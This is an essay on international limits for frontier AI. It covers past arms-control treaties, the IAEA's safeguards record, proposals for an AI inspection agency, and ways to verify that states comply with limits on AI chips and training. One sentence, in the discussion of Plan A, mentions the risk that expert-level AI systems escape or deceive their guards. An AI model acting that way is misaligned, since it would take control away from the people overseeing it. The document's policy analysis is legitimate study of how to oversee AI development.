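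The argument depends on leaders believing that a catastrophe would be very costly and is fairly likely. Roussel and colleagues call the perceived cost the key variable, but the assumed 15% risk matters as much. If leaders put the risk at 1% and nothing else changes, the lower threshold in the example rises from 1.5 to more than 36. The 15% comes from surveys in which 38% to 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Those results are compatible with an average of 15%, but also with quite different averages.

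Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, expert statements and opinion polls as evidence that the perceived cost is rising. These show what researchers and voters think, but the players in the model are governments, and Trump has called AI risk a "hoax". The model refutes the claim that racing is always in a state's interest, but whether it describes 2026 depends on what a few people in Washington and Beijing believe.

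### The battleship cap of 1922

The best precedent for a numerical cap is the Washington Naval Treaty. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could barely afford. When a conference opened in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the delegates by proposing that they stop and naming the ships each navy should scrap. Five countries signed the treaty in February 1922.

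| Country | Ratio | Battleships and battlecruisers (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 5 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 3 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 1.67 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 1.67 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns and, with a few exceptions, banned starting new ones for ten years. The navies scrapped or cancelled more than sixty large ships, built or half-built. The Americans sank the unfinished battleship *Washington* as a target in 1924. The treaty had no inspectors, but large-scale cheating would have been hard to hide because a battleship takes years to build in a shipyard that foreign diplomats can visit or watch.

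The admirals turned to cruisers, which the treaty limited to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns each but did not limit in number. The largest legal cruiser soon became the standard one, and all five navies built them. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed because the British and Americans could not agree on cruisers, and it took until 1930 for a new treaty, signed in London, to cap them. It limited cruisers with 8-inch guns more strictly than those with 6-inch guns. Japan then built the *Mogami* class with fifteen guns of about 6 inches, mounted so that the navy could later replace them with 8-inch guns, which it did.

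Japan's navy wanted 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. Many officers considered the ratio an insult as well as a danger, and in 1930 a nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted the London treaty. Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal in December 1934, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, nearly twice the old maximum size.

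The cap therefore stopped competition in battleships for about fifteen years and saved a great deal of money. That is a better record than people remember, given that a Pacific war followed. The cap worked by fixing a ranking of navies, which Japan, in third place, came to hate. An AI cap with the same threshold for every country would have the opposite political problem. The United States might resent it, since Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty gives up America's technological lead.

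### Missiles with many warheads

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced an even clearer case of substitution. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. Launchers were the obvious thing to count because satellites could photograph silos and submarines under construction.

But the agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile carried. The United States had already begun putting three warheads on one of its land-based missiles and about ten on a submarine missile, each aimed at a separate target. The Soviet Union began doing the same in the mid-1970s, with up to ten warheads on its largest missile. American strategic warheads rose from roughly 5,700 in 1972 to about 9,000 in the early 1980s, and Soviet ones from roughly 2,500 to about 7,000, while the number of launchers hardly changed.

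The negotiators had known about multiple warheads but failed to agree on restricting them, partly because the Americans did not want to give up their lead. A second agreement, in 1979, limited the number of warheads per missile but never formally took effect. The two countries agreed to cut the number of warheads in the START treaty of 1991, nineteen years after the first freeze.

### Would better algorithms undo a compute cap?

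Outsiders can count training compute, as they can missile launchers, but the capability that a given amount of either delivers can grow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of AI capability to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could use 10²² FLOP to do what now takes 10²⁴, without needing anyone's permission. To hold capability steady for five years, the treaty's authorities would have to lower the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in three days. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of compute by itself.

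The drafters' treaty would ban research on better general training methods, on training spread over many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips, while allowing AI research for particular uses such as medical diagnosis. They think the ban could be enforced because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Governments could also penalise violations and stop funding or publishing the work. But the drafters admit that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a quite different approach to AI and might well escape notice.

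Without this answer, the cap would fail faster than the naval cap did. But it is also the least tested part of the treaty, because states have kept weapon designs secret but have never stopped a worldwide field of research in which most of the basic knowledge is already public.

Plan A favors slowing algorithmic progress by agreement while keeping it in the open. A critic who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted security clearances and criminal penalties for spreading new methods, with Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another commenter objected that if those officials learned of a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know it and each could use it in secret. Publishing the method would be worse, since then anybody could use it. A third commenter thought the danger was smaller because roughly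 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If that is right, a cap on compute would also slow algorithmic progress.

A cap on training also doesn't stop developers from improving a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when it responds. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up AI research much. They warned that if such models did exist, governments would have to control how people used them, which is far more intrusive than controlling training. In August 2026 Kokotajlo said that AI was writing huge amounts of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, so the 2025 judgment, on which a simple treaty depends, may already be out of date.

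### Lost benefits and new powers

A halt would let people keep the AI they already use but delay later advances, including medical discoveries that might save lives. How much would be lost depends on the same forecasts that make a halt seem necessary. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, note that even in Plan A's slowdown the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. If AI can do that, thirty years without it would be an enormous loss. A halt would sacrifice less if AI is less capable, but there would also be less to fear. According to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the loudest critics of the plan doubt that AI will be so capable and see no reason to slow down.

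Kokotajlo told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers". His plan offers far more growth than MIRI's because it allows systems as good as the best human experts. But allowing such systems carries the risk that they escape or deceive the people guarding them.

The danger of authoritarian misuse is harder to answer. Under MIRI's treaty, governments would track where AI researchers work, question them, and punish them for publishing or teaching forbidden ideas. They would know where nearly every powerful AI chip is and might be able to switch the chips off remotely. A government could use these powers to silence a critic or ruin an unfriendly company. Two governments could also amend the treaty without anyone else's vote, and members could sabotage or bomb a project in a country that had never signed.

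Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because whoever controls the first superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, could hold power that nobody could take back. This argument is strong if superintelligence is near and controllable. It is weaker if the emergency never comes, since the surveillance would begin on the first day regardless. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control as safeguards. These might restrain an American agency that has to answer to courts, but they would do much less to protect a researcher in China.

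Plan A's openness would make it easier to catch a regulator who punishes one company and excuses another for the same work, because everyone could see what each company is training. But the published research would also reach whoever was hiding the missing 1.5% of chips.

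## Setting up an inspection agency: the IAEA's record and an IAEA for AI

MIRI's treaty and Plan A both depend on inspectors who could enter data centres in rival countries. People who propose such inspectors usually have in mind the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and check that nobody turned it to military use. But the IAEA mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agency would have to start with the two countries furthest ahead in AI.

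### The bargain and the order in which states built it

Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect all their civil nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to civil nuclear technology and can expect help with it. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but promise to pursue disarmament. The treaty took effect in 1970 and now has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). Any member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

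Members also gain because their neighbours make the same promise, which was probably worth more to many of them than help with reactors.

The NPT's terms favor the five nuclear powers. They don't have to admit inspectors, though each has volunteered some civil facilities for inspection and can withdraw material from them, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains. Their promise to disarm has no deadline, and the world's arsenals grew from about 40,000 warheads in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986. The NPT may have kept new countries from getting the bomb, but it did not stop the superpowers' arms race.

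The IAEA is eleven years older than the NPT. At first its inspectors could check only the reactors and fuel that a state had agreed to put under safeguards, often because a foreign supplier insisted. The NPT made inspection compulsory for members without nuclear weapons. In the early 1970s the agency adopted a model agreement covering all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, but in practice inspectors mostly checked what the government had declared.

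After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA then began to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement under which a state reports on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, and admits inspectors to more places. Many states have not accepted it. For 46 of them, the agency confirmed only that the material they had declared was in peaceful use and could not rule out undeclared material, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024).

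### Safeguards in numbers

Safeguards work much like a financial audit. A government declares its nuclear material, and the company or agency that runs each plant records what comes in and goes out. Inspectors check these records, count and weigh the material, take samples, and leave seals and cameras to monitor it between visits.

To decide how hard to look, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material with which somebody might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For uranium it counts only uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of it, and enrichment raises the share. The agency also estimates how long a state with everything else ready would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The last column of the table gives the detection goals, as reported by Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel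 Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Inspectors should detect a diversion within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium, or uranium enriched to 20% or more | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from most other forms | One month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
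| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The goals leave little time to respond. A state that diverted plutonium metal just after an inspection could have bomb parts ready within a month.

The quantities are partly political. The US Department of Energy's own figure for plutonium is 4 kg, half the IAEA's. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that if the agency adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its members already underfund it.

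### A missing-material calculation

At the end of each accounting period, inspectors compare the material that should be in a plant with the material they find there. The US Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for* gives the equation:

Missing material = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 7,500 kg and ships out 7,400 kg. It should have 400 kg left, but inspectors measure 392 kg. The missing 8 kg is enough for a bomb by the IAEA's standard.

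A gap in the books may also be only measurement error. If measurements of the 7,500 kg have a typical error of 1%, the books can easily be off by 75 kg in either direction. To keep false alarms to no more than 5% of years without theft, inspectors have to set the alarm at about 123 kg, or 1.645 times the typical error. The alarm would then have a 95% chance of detecting a theft only if the thief took about 246 kg, enough for thirty bombs. A theft of 8 kg would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%.

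Lyman takes the 246 kg estimate from Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who calculated it in 1990 for a plant then planned at Rokkasho in Japan. Taking stock every month instead of every year would reduce the figure to about 20 kg, if the errors stayed at 1% and the stocktaking added no errors of its own. That is still enough for more than two bombs, and the plant would have to stop work for each stocktaking.

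Actual plants have had large discrepancies in their plutonium accounts. Dawn reported that in January 2003 Japan admitted its plant at Tokai had extracted 6,890 kg of plutonium from used fuel since 1977, 206 kg less than expected. Officials later attributed all but 59 kg to waste and radioactive decay, though Lyman doubts anyone could know this so precisely. At a fuel factory on the same site, about 69 kg was unaccounted for by 1994, apparently because powder had stuck to the equipment. The operator spent $100 million cleaning and replacing the equipment. At Sellafield in England, a pipe leaked for about eight months before anyone noticed that about 190 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for.

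None of this plutonium is known to have reached a bomb-maker. But at plants that handle powders and liquids in bulk, accounting alone cannot rule out a theft large enough for a weapon, so inspectors also depend on cameras, seals and surprise visits.

### The record, country by country

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited its declared fuel and reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found nothing missing. Meanwhile thousands of Iraqis were working on a bomb at other sites and in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not enter. After the 1991 war the UN Security Council let inspectors go anywhere in Iraq, and within a few years they had uncovered and dismantled the programme. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revival. The inspectors were right, but they could not convince the United States government, which had decided on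 war and invaded anyway.

North Korea's case shows that detection alone achieves little. Inspectors began work there in 1992, after the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Laboratory tests showed that it had separated plutonium more than once. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT. The agency referred the matter to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

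A deal with the United States in 1994 then froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working to enrich uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, withdrew from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006, fourteen years after the inspectors' first discovery. Other governments therefore had a long time to respond and used it to get the freeze, but they never found a penalty or reward that would make North Korea give up its programme.

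South Africa is the agency's clearest success, though the country had already decided to disarm. The government built six bombs outside the NPT, dismantled them, joined the treaty in 1991 and revealed the programme in 1993. Because it wanted the past programme accounted for, inspectors were able to do so by checking production records and interviewing former staff. They found no sign that the government had kept any weapons material.

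Libya, an NPT member since 1975, bought enrichment equipment and a bomb design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Inspectors missed this, but American and British intelligence agencies discovered it, and in October 2003 they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts intercepted on its way to Libya. Muammar Gaddafi gave up the programme that December, and the IAEA then helped verify its removal. Eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him, which North Korea has cited as a reason for keeping its own bombs.

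The IAEA's safeguards have worked well at declared sites, but secret sites have usually been found through spies or defectors, or after the country lost a war. Inspectors missed Iraq's programme in the late 1980s and also Libya's, and an exile group was the first to publicise Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz, in 2002. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) is therefore too generous when it calls the safeguards "extraordinarily successful", with Iraq as the exception.

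### Iran up to November 2026

In September 2005 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to declare nuclear material and activities. In February 2006 the board asked the agency to report this to the Security Council, which adopted Resolution 1696 in July, according to NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group. The Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran in December, fifteen months after the board's finding.

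In 2015 Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to accept much closer inspection. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually abandoned the limits. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. This contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 25 kg.

On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach again for not explaining uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing the next day, and inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. The agency's rules required the board to report the breach to the Security Council, but the board repeatedly delayed to give Iran time to cooperate, according to the American statement *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). It finally voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. *IAEA board passes resolution reporting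 Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026) notes that the Council is unlikely to do much, because Russia and China can veto any action and both voted against the resolution.

The board took almost fifteen months to report the breach, although the agency aims to detect diverted weapons material within one month. Fifteen months is far longer than the American lead in frontier AI, so an AI agency that copied the IAEA's procedures could detect a violation immediately and still not report it until the violator had overtaken everyone else.

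The diplomats who wrote the 2015 Iran deal made sure that a veto could not block the return of UN sanctions. If one party complained of a serious violation, the old sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto would help restore them. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in September 2025, and only four countries voted to keep the sanctions lifted, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. An AI agreement could use the same device, for example by making export controls on chips return automatically. But this would only ensure that the penalty was imposed on time, and in Iran's case the penalty did not bring the inspectors back.

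By November the IAEA still could not say where the enriched uranium was, though it believed that more than 200 kg remained at one site. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that in the previous quarter its inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station. The United States, Britain, France and Germany complained in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that Iran had not given the agency the precise location of a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Bills to leave the NPT are already before the Iranian parliament, which could pass them quickly if the leadership decided to withdraw, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО* (2026).

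Iran argues that it need not accept full inspection while the United States threatens to attack it. It accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' authority as cover for attacks, and military action has followed IAEA findings twice in eighteen months, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). The argument is convenient for Iran, which was hiding things long before it was bombed. But any government will be reluctant to tell inspectors where its most valuable sites are if it expects an enemy to use that information to choose targets. This is a problem for the idea, favoured by Hendrycks and colleagues, of using the threat of sabotage to get inspectors into AI projects.

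### Did the NPT itself slow the spread of the bomb?

In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Five are recognised as nuclear-weapon states by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea is the sixth. The other three, India, Israel and Pakistan, never joined the treaty. Israel is the only one of the nine that does not admit to having nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan let the IAEA inspect particular facilities, but not their weapons programmes. India made the plutonium for its first test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

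The treaty may not be the reason so few countries have the bomb. Countries that did not want the bomb had little reason not to sign, while those that wanted it most stayed out. So members would have fewer bombs than non-members even if the treaty had no effect.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated each country's general willingness to make treaty commitments and allowed for it in a statistical comparison of members and non-members. Countries that had ratified the NPT were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that countries which readily join treaties would have behaved well anyway. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that a government ratified the NPT only after privately deciding against a bomb, because its record on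 other treaties wouldn't reveal that decision. Also, only a dozen or so countries have seriously sought nuclear weapons since 1970, so a few unusual cases could affect the result.

American pressure explains some of the restraint. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 while secretly working towards a bomb, and dropped the effort after Washington threatened to withdraw its support. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that sanctions work mainly as a threat, which deters countries that depend on the United States from starting a programme. They look ineffective because Washington ends up imposing them only on countries that care less about them.

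The treaty and the pressure probably reinforced each other, since the NPT gave Washington a rule to enforce and inspectors to report when a country had broken it. This is discouraging for an AI agreement, because no outside power could put that kind of pressure on both the United States and China.

### The 2026 Review Conference

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to fail in this way. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that a major obstacle was a sentence saying Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites.

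The dispute over Iran obscured an older one about the original bargain. The five recognised nuclear powers disagreed about one another's arsenals but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Many countries without nuclear weapons were unhappy that the draft did not commit the five to resume arms control talks urgently.

The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called the third failure "disastrous for this regime". But the treaty remains in force, and inspections do not depend on the conference document. A withdrawal by Iran would do more harm than this failure. Members plan to hold the next review in 2031.

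### Proposals for an AI agency

In May 2023 three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. In their proposal, projects above some threshold of capability or compute would be subject to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies deployed them. The next month the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported the idea of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA but added that only member states could create one.

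These were suggestions more than plans. A detailed plan came from Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, who proposed an International AI Agency that would spread the benefits of frontier AI as well as check its safety, much as the IAEA promotes nuclear power. States would build it in five phases:

1. Government AI safety institutes test new frontier models for dangerous abilities.
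2. The institutes share data and methods, and their best practice becomes a common standard.
3. Governments agree on levels of risk, and on the precautions for each, at international AI summits.
4. The agency compares companies' behaviour with their promises and tries out remote monitoring.
5. Inspectors visit the largest data centres. To protect trade secrets, they might examine only randomly chosen chips, to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring.

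Some of the early work has happened. For example, the British and American testing centres assessed Kimi K3 together. The third phase is much harder because it requires governments to accept common rules, which Trump opposes.

A separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give countries a reason to cooperate. It is modelled on the NPT's rule that members may export nuclear material only to countries that accept safeguards. Members of the agreement would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that followed the agency's standards. They would begin by giving each chip an identity number and recording its owner, which would require reports from as few as six companies, including Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. They would then add random audits, followed by security features on the chips. They would cut off countries that refused to take part only after completing these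 steps.

Belfield thinks the threat would work because chips are hard to stockpile. A country that loses access to new ones soon falls behind, whereas plutonium remains usable for decades. The agreement would also not affect most of the computer industry, since it would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips.

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify countries instead of inspecting companies, much as the UN's aviation agency audits national regulators. This would be less intrusive and probably easier to agree on. But it relies on national regulators to report honestly on their own companies, and a rival in an arms race would doubt that they do.

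### The case against copying the IAEA

Afina and Lewis made the main objections to an IAEA for AI in a June 2023 piece for the London think tank Chatham House. They argued that Hiroshima had shown everyone what nuclear weapons could do, whereas there was no hard scientific evidence that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. They also argued that inspectors can detect tiny traces of the special materials needed for nuclear weapons, while AI is software that people use for almost everything and that nobody could contain once anyone could download it.

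Belfield replies that tests of frontier models can supply the missing evidence. There is more of it than in 2023, including the software flaws that Mythos found. A dangerous hacking tool may be enough to justify inspection, even if it is not a proven threat to human survival. Governments agreed to inspect reactors without proof that one reactor could end the world.

Belfield argues that although a finished model is only a file, training a frontier model takes huge, expensive and visible data centres. Inspectors could therefore watch the training, as they watch uranium enrichment. This is right as long as dangerous systems need enormous amounts of compute, and Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if they stopped needing it.

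Afina and Lewis preferred a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration to approve AI products, and an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess evidence. Governments have so far come closer to the second proposal. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, which can report on risks but cannot carry out inspections.

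### What carries over from uranium to AI

| | Nuclear | AI | Does the IAEA model fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Advanced chips | Yes |
| Suppliers | 6 to 59 manufacturers for each controlled dual-use product | 1 to 3 companies at many steps | Yes, better than for uranium |
| Counting the input | Hard for powders and liquids | Easy, because chips are separate items | Yes, but the count does not show what the chips are computing |
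| Telling civil from military | Weapons need much higher enrichment than most reactors | The same model can do both | Poorly |
| Copying the product | Each bomb needs new material | Anyone who has the file can copy a model | No |
| Owners | Mostly states and closely regulated utilities | Mostly private companies with trade secrets | With difficulty |
| Agreed danger level | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | None | No |
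| Main countries to inspect | Those without the weapon | Those in the lead | No |

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium. Where the IAEA counts separate items such as fuel assemblies, it expects no missing material, because none is left behind in pipes. An AI agency could in principle account for chips just as exactly if it knew how many the factories had made. That would remove the statistical problem at Rokkasho, but inspectors would still have to find out whether a registered chip was serving customers or training a forbidden model.

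The lack of an agreed danger level is a serious problem for AI inspection. Even for plutonium, where physics determines roughly how much a bomb needs, the IAEA and the US government use figures that differ by a factor of two. For AI, MIRI's proposed treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, while several of the rules that Belfield reviews apply extra scrutiny only from around 10²⁶, a hundred times higher. The right figure also falls as algorithms improve. The compute needed for a given AI capability is estimated to shrink more than eightfold in two years, which is like the IAEA's 8 kg figure for plutonium falling below 1 kg.

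A forbidden AI model would be harder to eliminate than forbidden nuclear equipment because it can be copied. When IAEA inspectors found Iraq's secret equipment, they could destroy it, and Iraq would have needed years to replace it. Inspectors who found a forbidden model could wipe the computers, but they could not be sure that nobody had kept a copy. An AI agency would therefore have to catch violations before training finished, so it would need a shorter detection time than the IAEA's one month for plutonium.

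Private ownership makes access harder. A government can order its own laboratory to admit inspectors, but a company may fight the order in court, and its secrets are worth a great deal to competitors. Inspectors from a rival country might also be spies. Iran raised a similar fear in November, after the United States offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and the IAEA had to assure Iran that it would try to protect confidential information.

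A country under full IAEA safeguards may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military use, such as powering a submarine, if it promises not to make a bomb with the material. Few countries have wanted to use this exemption. A similar exemption for military AI would let governments move their most advanced projects out of the inspectors' reach.

Copying the IAEA's slow growth would also be risky. The agency took about thirteen years to get its model inspection agreement and forty to get the Additional Protocol. Belfield accepts that the AI institutions may also take decades and thinks each step can prepare the next. But a government that expects superintelligence in the next few years would need to start with the later steps.

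### Which countries would be inside

The IAEA's system suited the superpowers because it mostly restricted other countries. Hatz describes an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union were each vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. On this view, the United States and China might agree to keep frontier AI from everyone else long before they agreed to limit themselves. That would help somewhat by reducing the number of countries in the race, but the two leaders would still be racing. Other countries would have the same complaint they have about the NPT, and the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which want to buy a lot of chips, would probably be among the first to make it.

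Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that also includes China. He lists general hostility, Chinese anger about export controls and American fear of espionage as obstacles to including China. An allied agency could raise standards and keep companies from moving to the country with the weakest rules, but it could not tell Washington what Chinese laboratories were doing or reassure Beijing about American ones.

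Under the chip agreement, China could buy advanced chips again if it accepted inspection. This offer is worth less as Chinese factories improve and whenever Washington allows chip sales on other terms. Trump, for example, let Nvidia sell H200s to China in exchange for a share of the revenue rather than inspections.

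## Measuring compliance with limits on AI

An inspector inside a rival's data centre will learn things unrelated to the agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this side effect is the main obstacle to arms control. A state can always prove its honesty by letting the other side look everywhere, but few states dare to. The usual explanation, that states fear secret cheating, therefore seems incomplete.

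In their account, an agreement has to meet two conditions. Monitoring must make detection likely enough to deter cheating. It must also not give the monitoring state so large a military advantage that it would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. If no level of access meets both conditions, two states won't reach an agreement, even if both would gain from one.

Iraq blocked United Nations inspectors in the 1990s mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of his Special Security Office, which concealed weapons work but also guarded Saddam. The CIA, which was helping his opponents, had infiltrated the inspection teams. The US government took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Britain refused inspections between the world wars because its stocks of war material were so low that inspections would have shown France how little a British promise of defence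 was worth.

Inspecting AI could expose more than inspecting missiles, because anyone who copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) has the model, while a missile still has to be built after someone sees its design.

### What the missile treaties let inspectors see

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could not count these missiles reliably because crews drove them around on mobile launchers. The United States at first demanded "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms.

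The final treaty gave both sides less access. Each government listed its missiles, launchers and bases, updated the list every six months, and let the other side watch the missiles being destroyed. Inspectors also monitored the gate of one missile factory in each country. The Soviet factory made a permitted missile, the SS-25, that was hard to tell from the banned SS-20. According to Coe and Vaynman, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the factory was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), inspectors also had a detector that told the two missiles apart by the neutrons from their warheads.

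Soviet leaders accepted inspections partly because they decided their generals were protecting bureaucratic incompetence more than military power. The severity of the trade-off is therefore partly a matter of opinion, and new leaders can judge it differently.

The treaty also limited how long the inspections would last, which Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, see as another way to protect secrets. The inspections ended in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile and left the treaty in 2019. The inspectors might have missed that missile even if they had stayed, because they had watched only one factory gate.

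The START treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 warheads, but satellites can't count the warheads inside a closed missile. The negotiators therefore agreed on counting rules that treated every missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of warheads, whatever was on it, so each side only had to count missiles. Some of the rules were generous. For example, a bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, though it could carry more than a dozen bombs.

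Under New START, signed in 2010, the United States and Russia counted the warheads actually on each missile. The host country told visiting inspectors how many warheads each missile at the base carried. The inspectors picked a missile, and the host opened it with the warheads covered, so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

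### What inspectors of AI would have to establish

The simplest counting rule for AI would assume that every chip spends all its time on training. Inspectors could easily check compliance with this rule, but a company that used its chips only to serve customers would appear to break a training limit. Inspectors therefore have to find out what the chips are doing.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks for projects that use thousands of advanced chips over several months. Inspectors must establish that the declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that known data centres ran no other large jobs, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheat will target the weakest check. The paper proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do all four tasks.

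| Layer | What it could catch | What it could miss | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | False or missing records of what a chip ran | Almost anything, if the owner breaks the security | Early versions exist but are probably not secure enough | Models and data, and chip designs if outsiders check them |
| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | Traffic the taps do not reach or cannot decrypt | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware | Models and data passing through |
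| Sensors, with reruns of sampled work | Large undeclared jobs and false declarations | Jobs smaller than the measurement error | Several technical problems unsolved | Code, data and models used in the reruns |
| Whistleblowers | Anything an employee knows and reports | A project with a small, loyal staff | Could start soon | Whatever employees reveal beyond the agreed subjects |
| Interviews with staff | Stories that do not match | Well-rehearsed lies | Could start soon | Answers that stray beyond the agreed questions |
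| National intelligence | Violations at sites the host hides | Small projects with good security | In use now | Anything spies can reach |

### Chips made and sold

Tracking chips is the main technical way to find hidden data centres. Belfield's chip agreement includes identity numbers and random audits, and Baker and colleagues would continue such checks until the chips are destroyed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a worldwide registry and checks on buyers, like those banks make on new customers.

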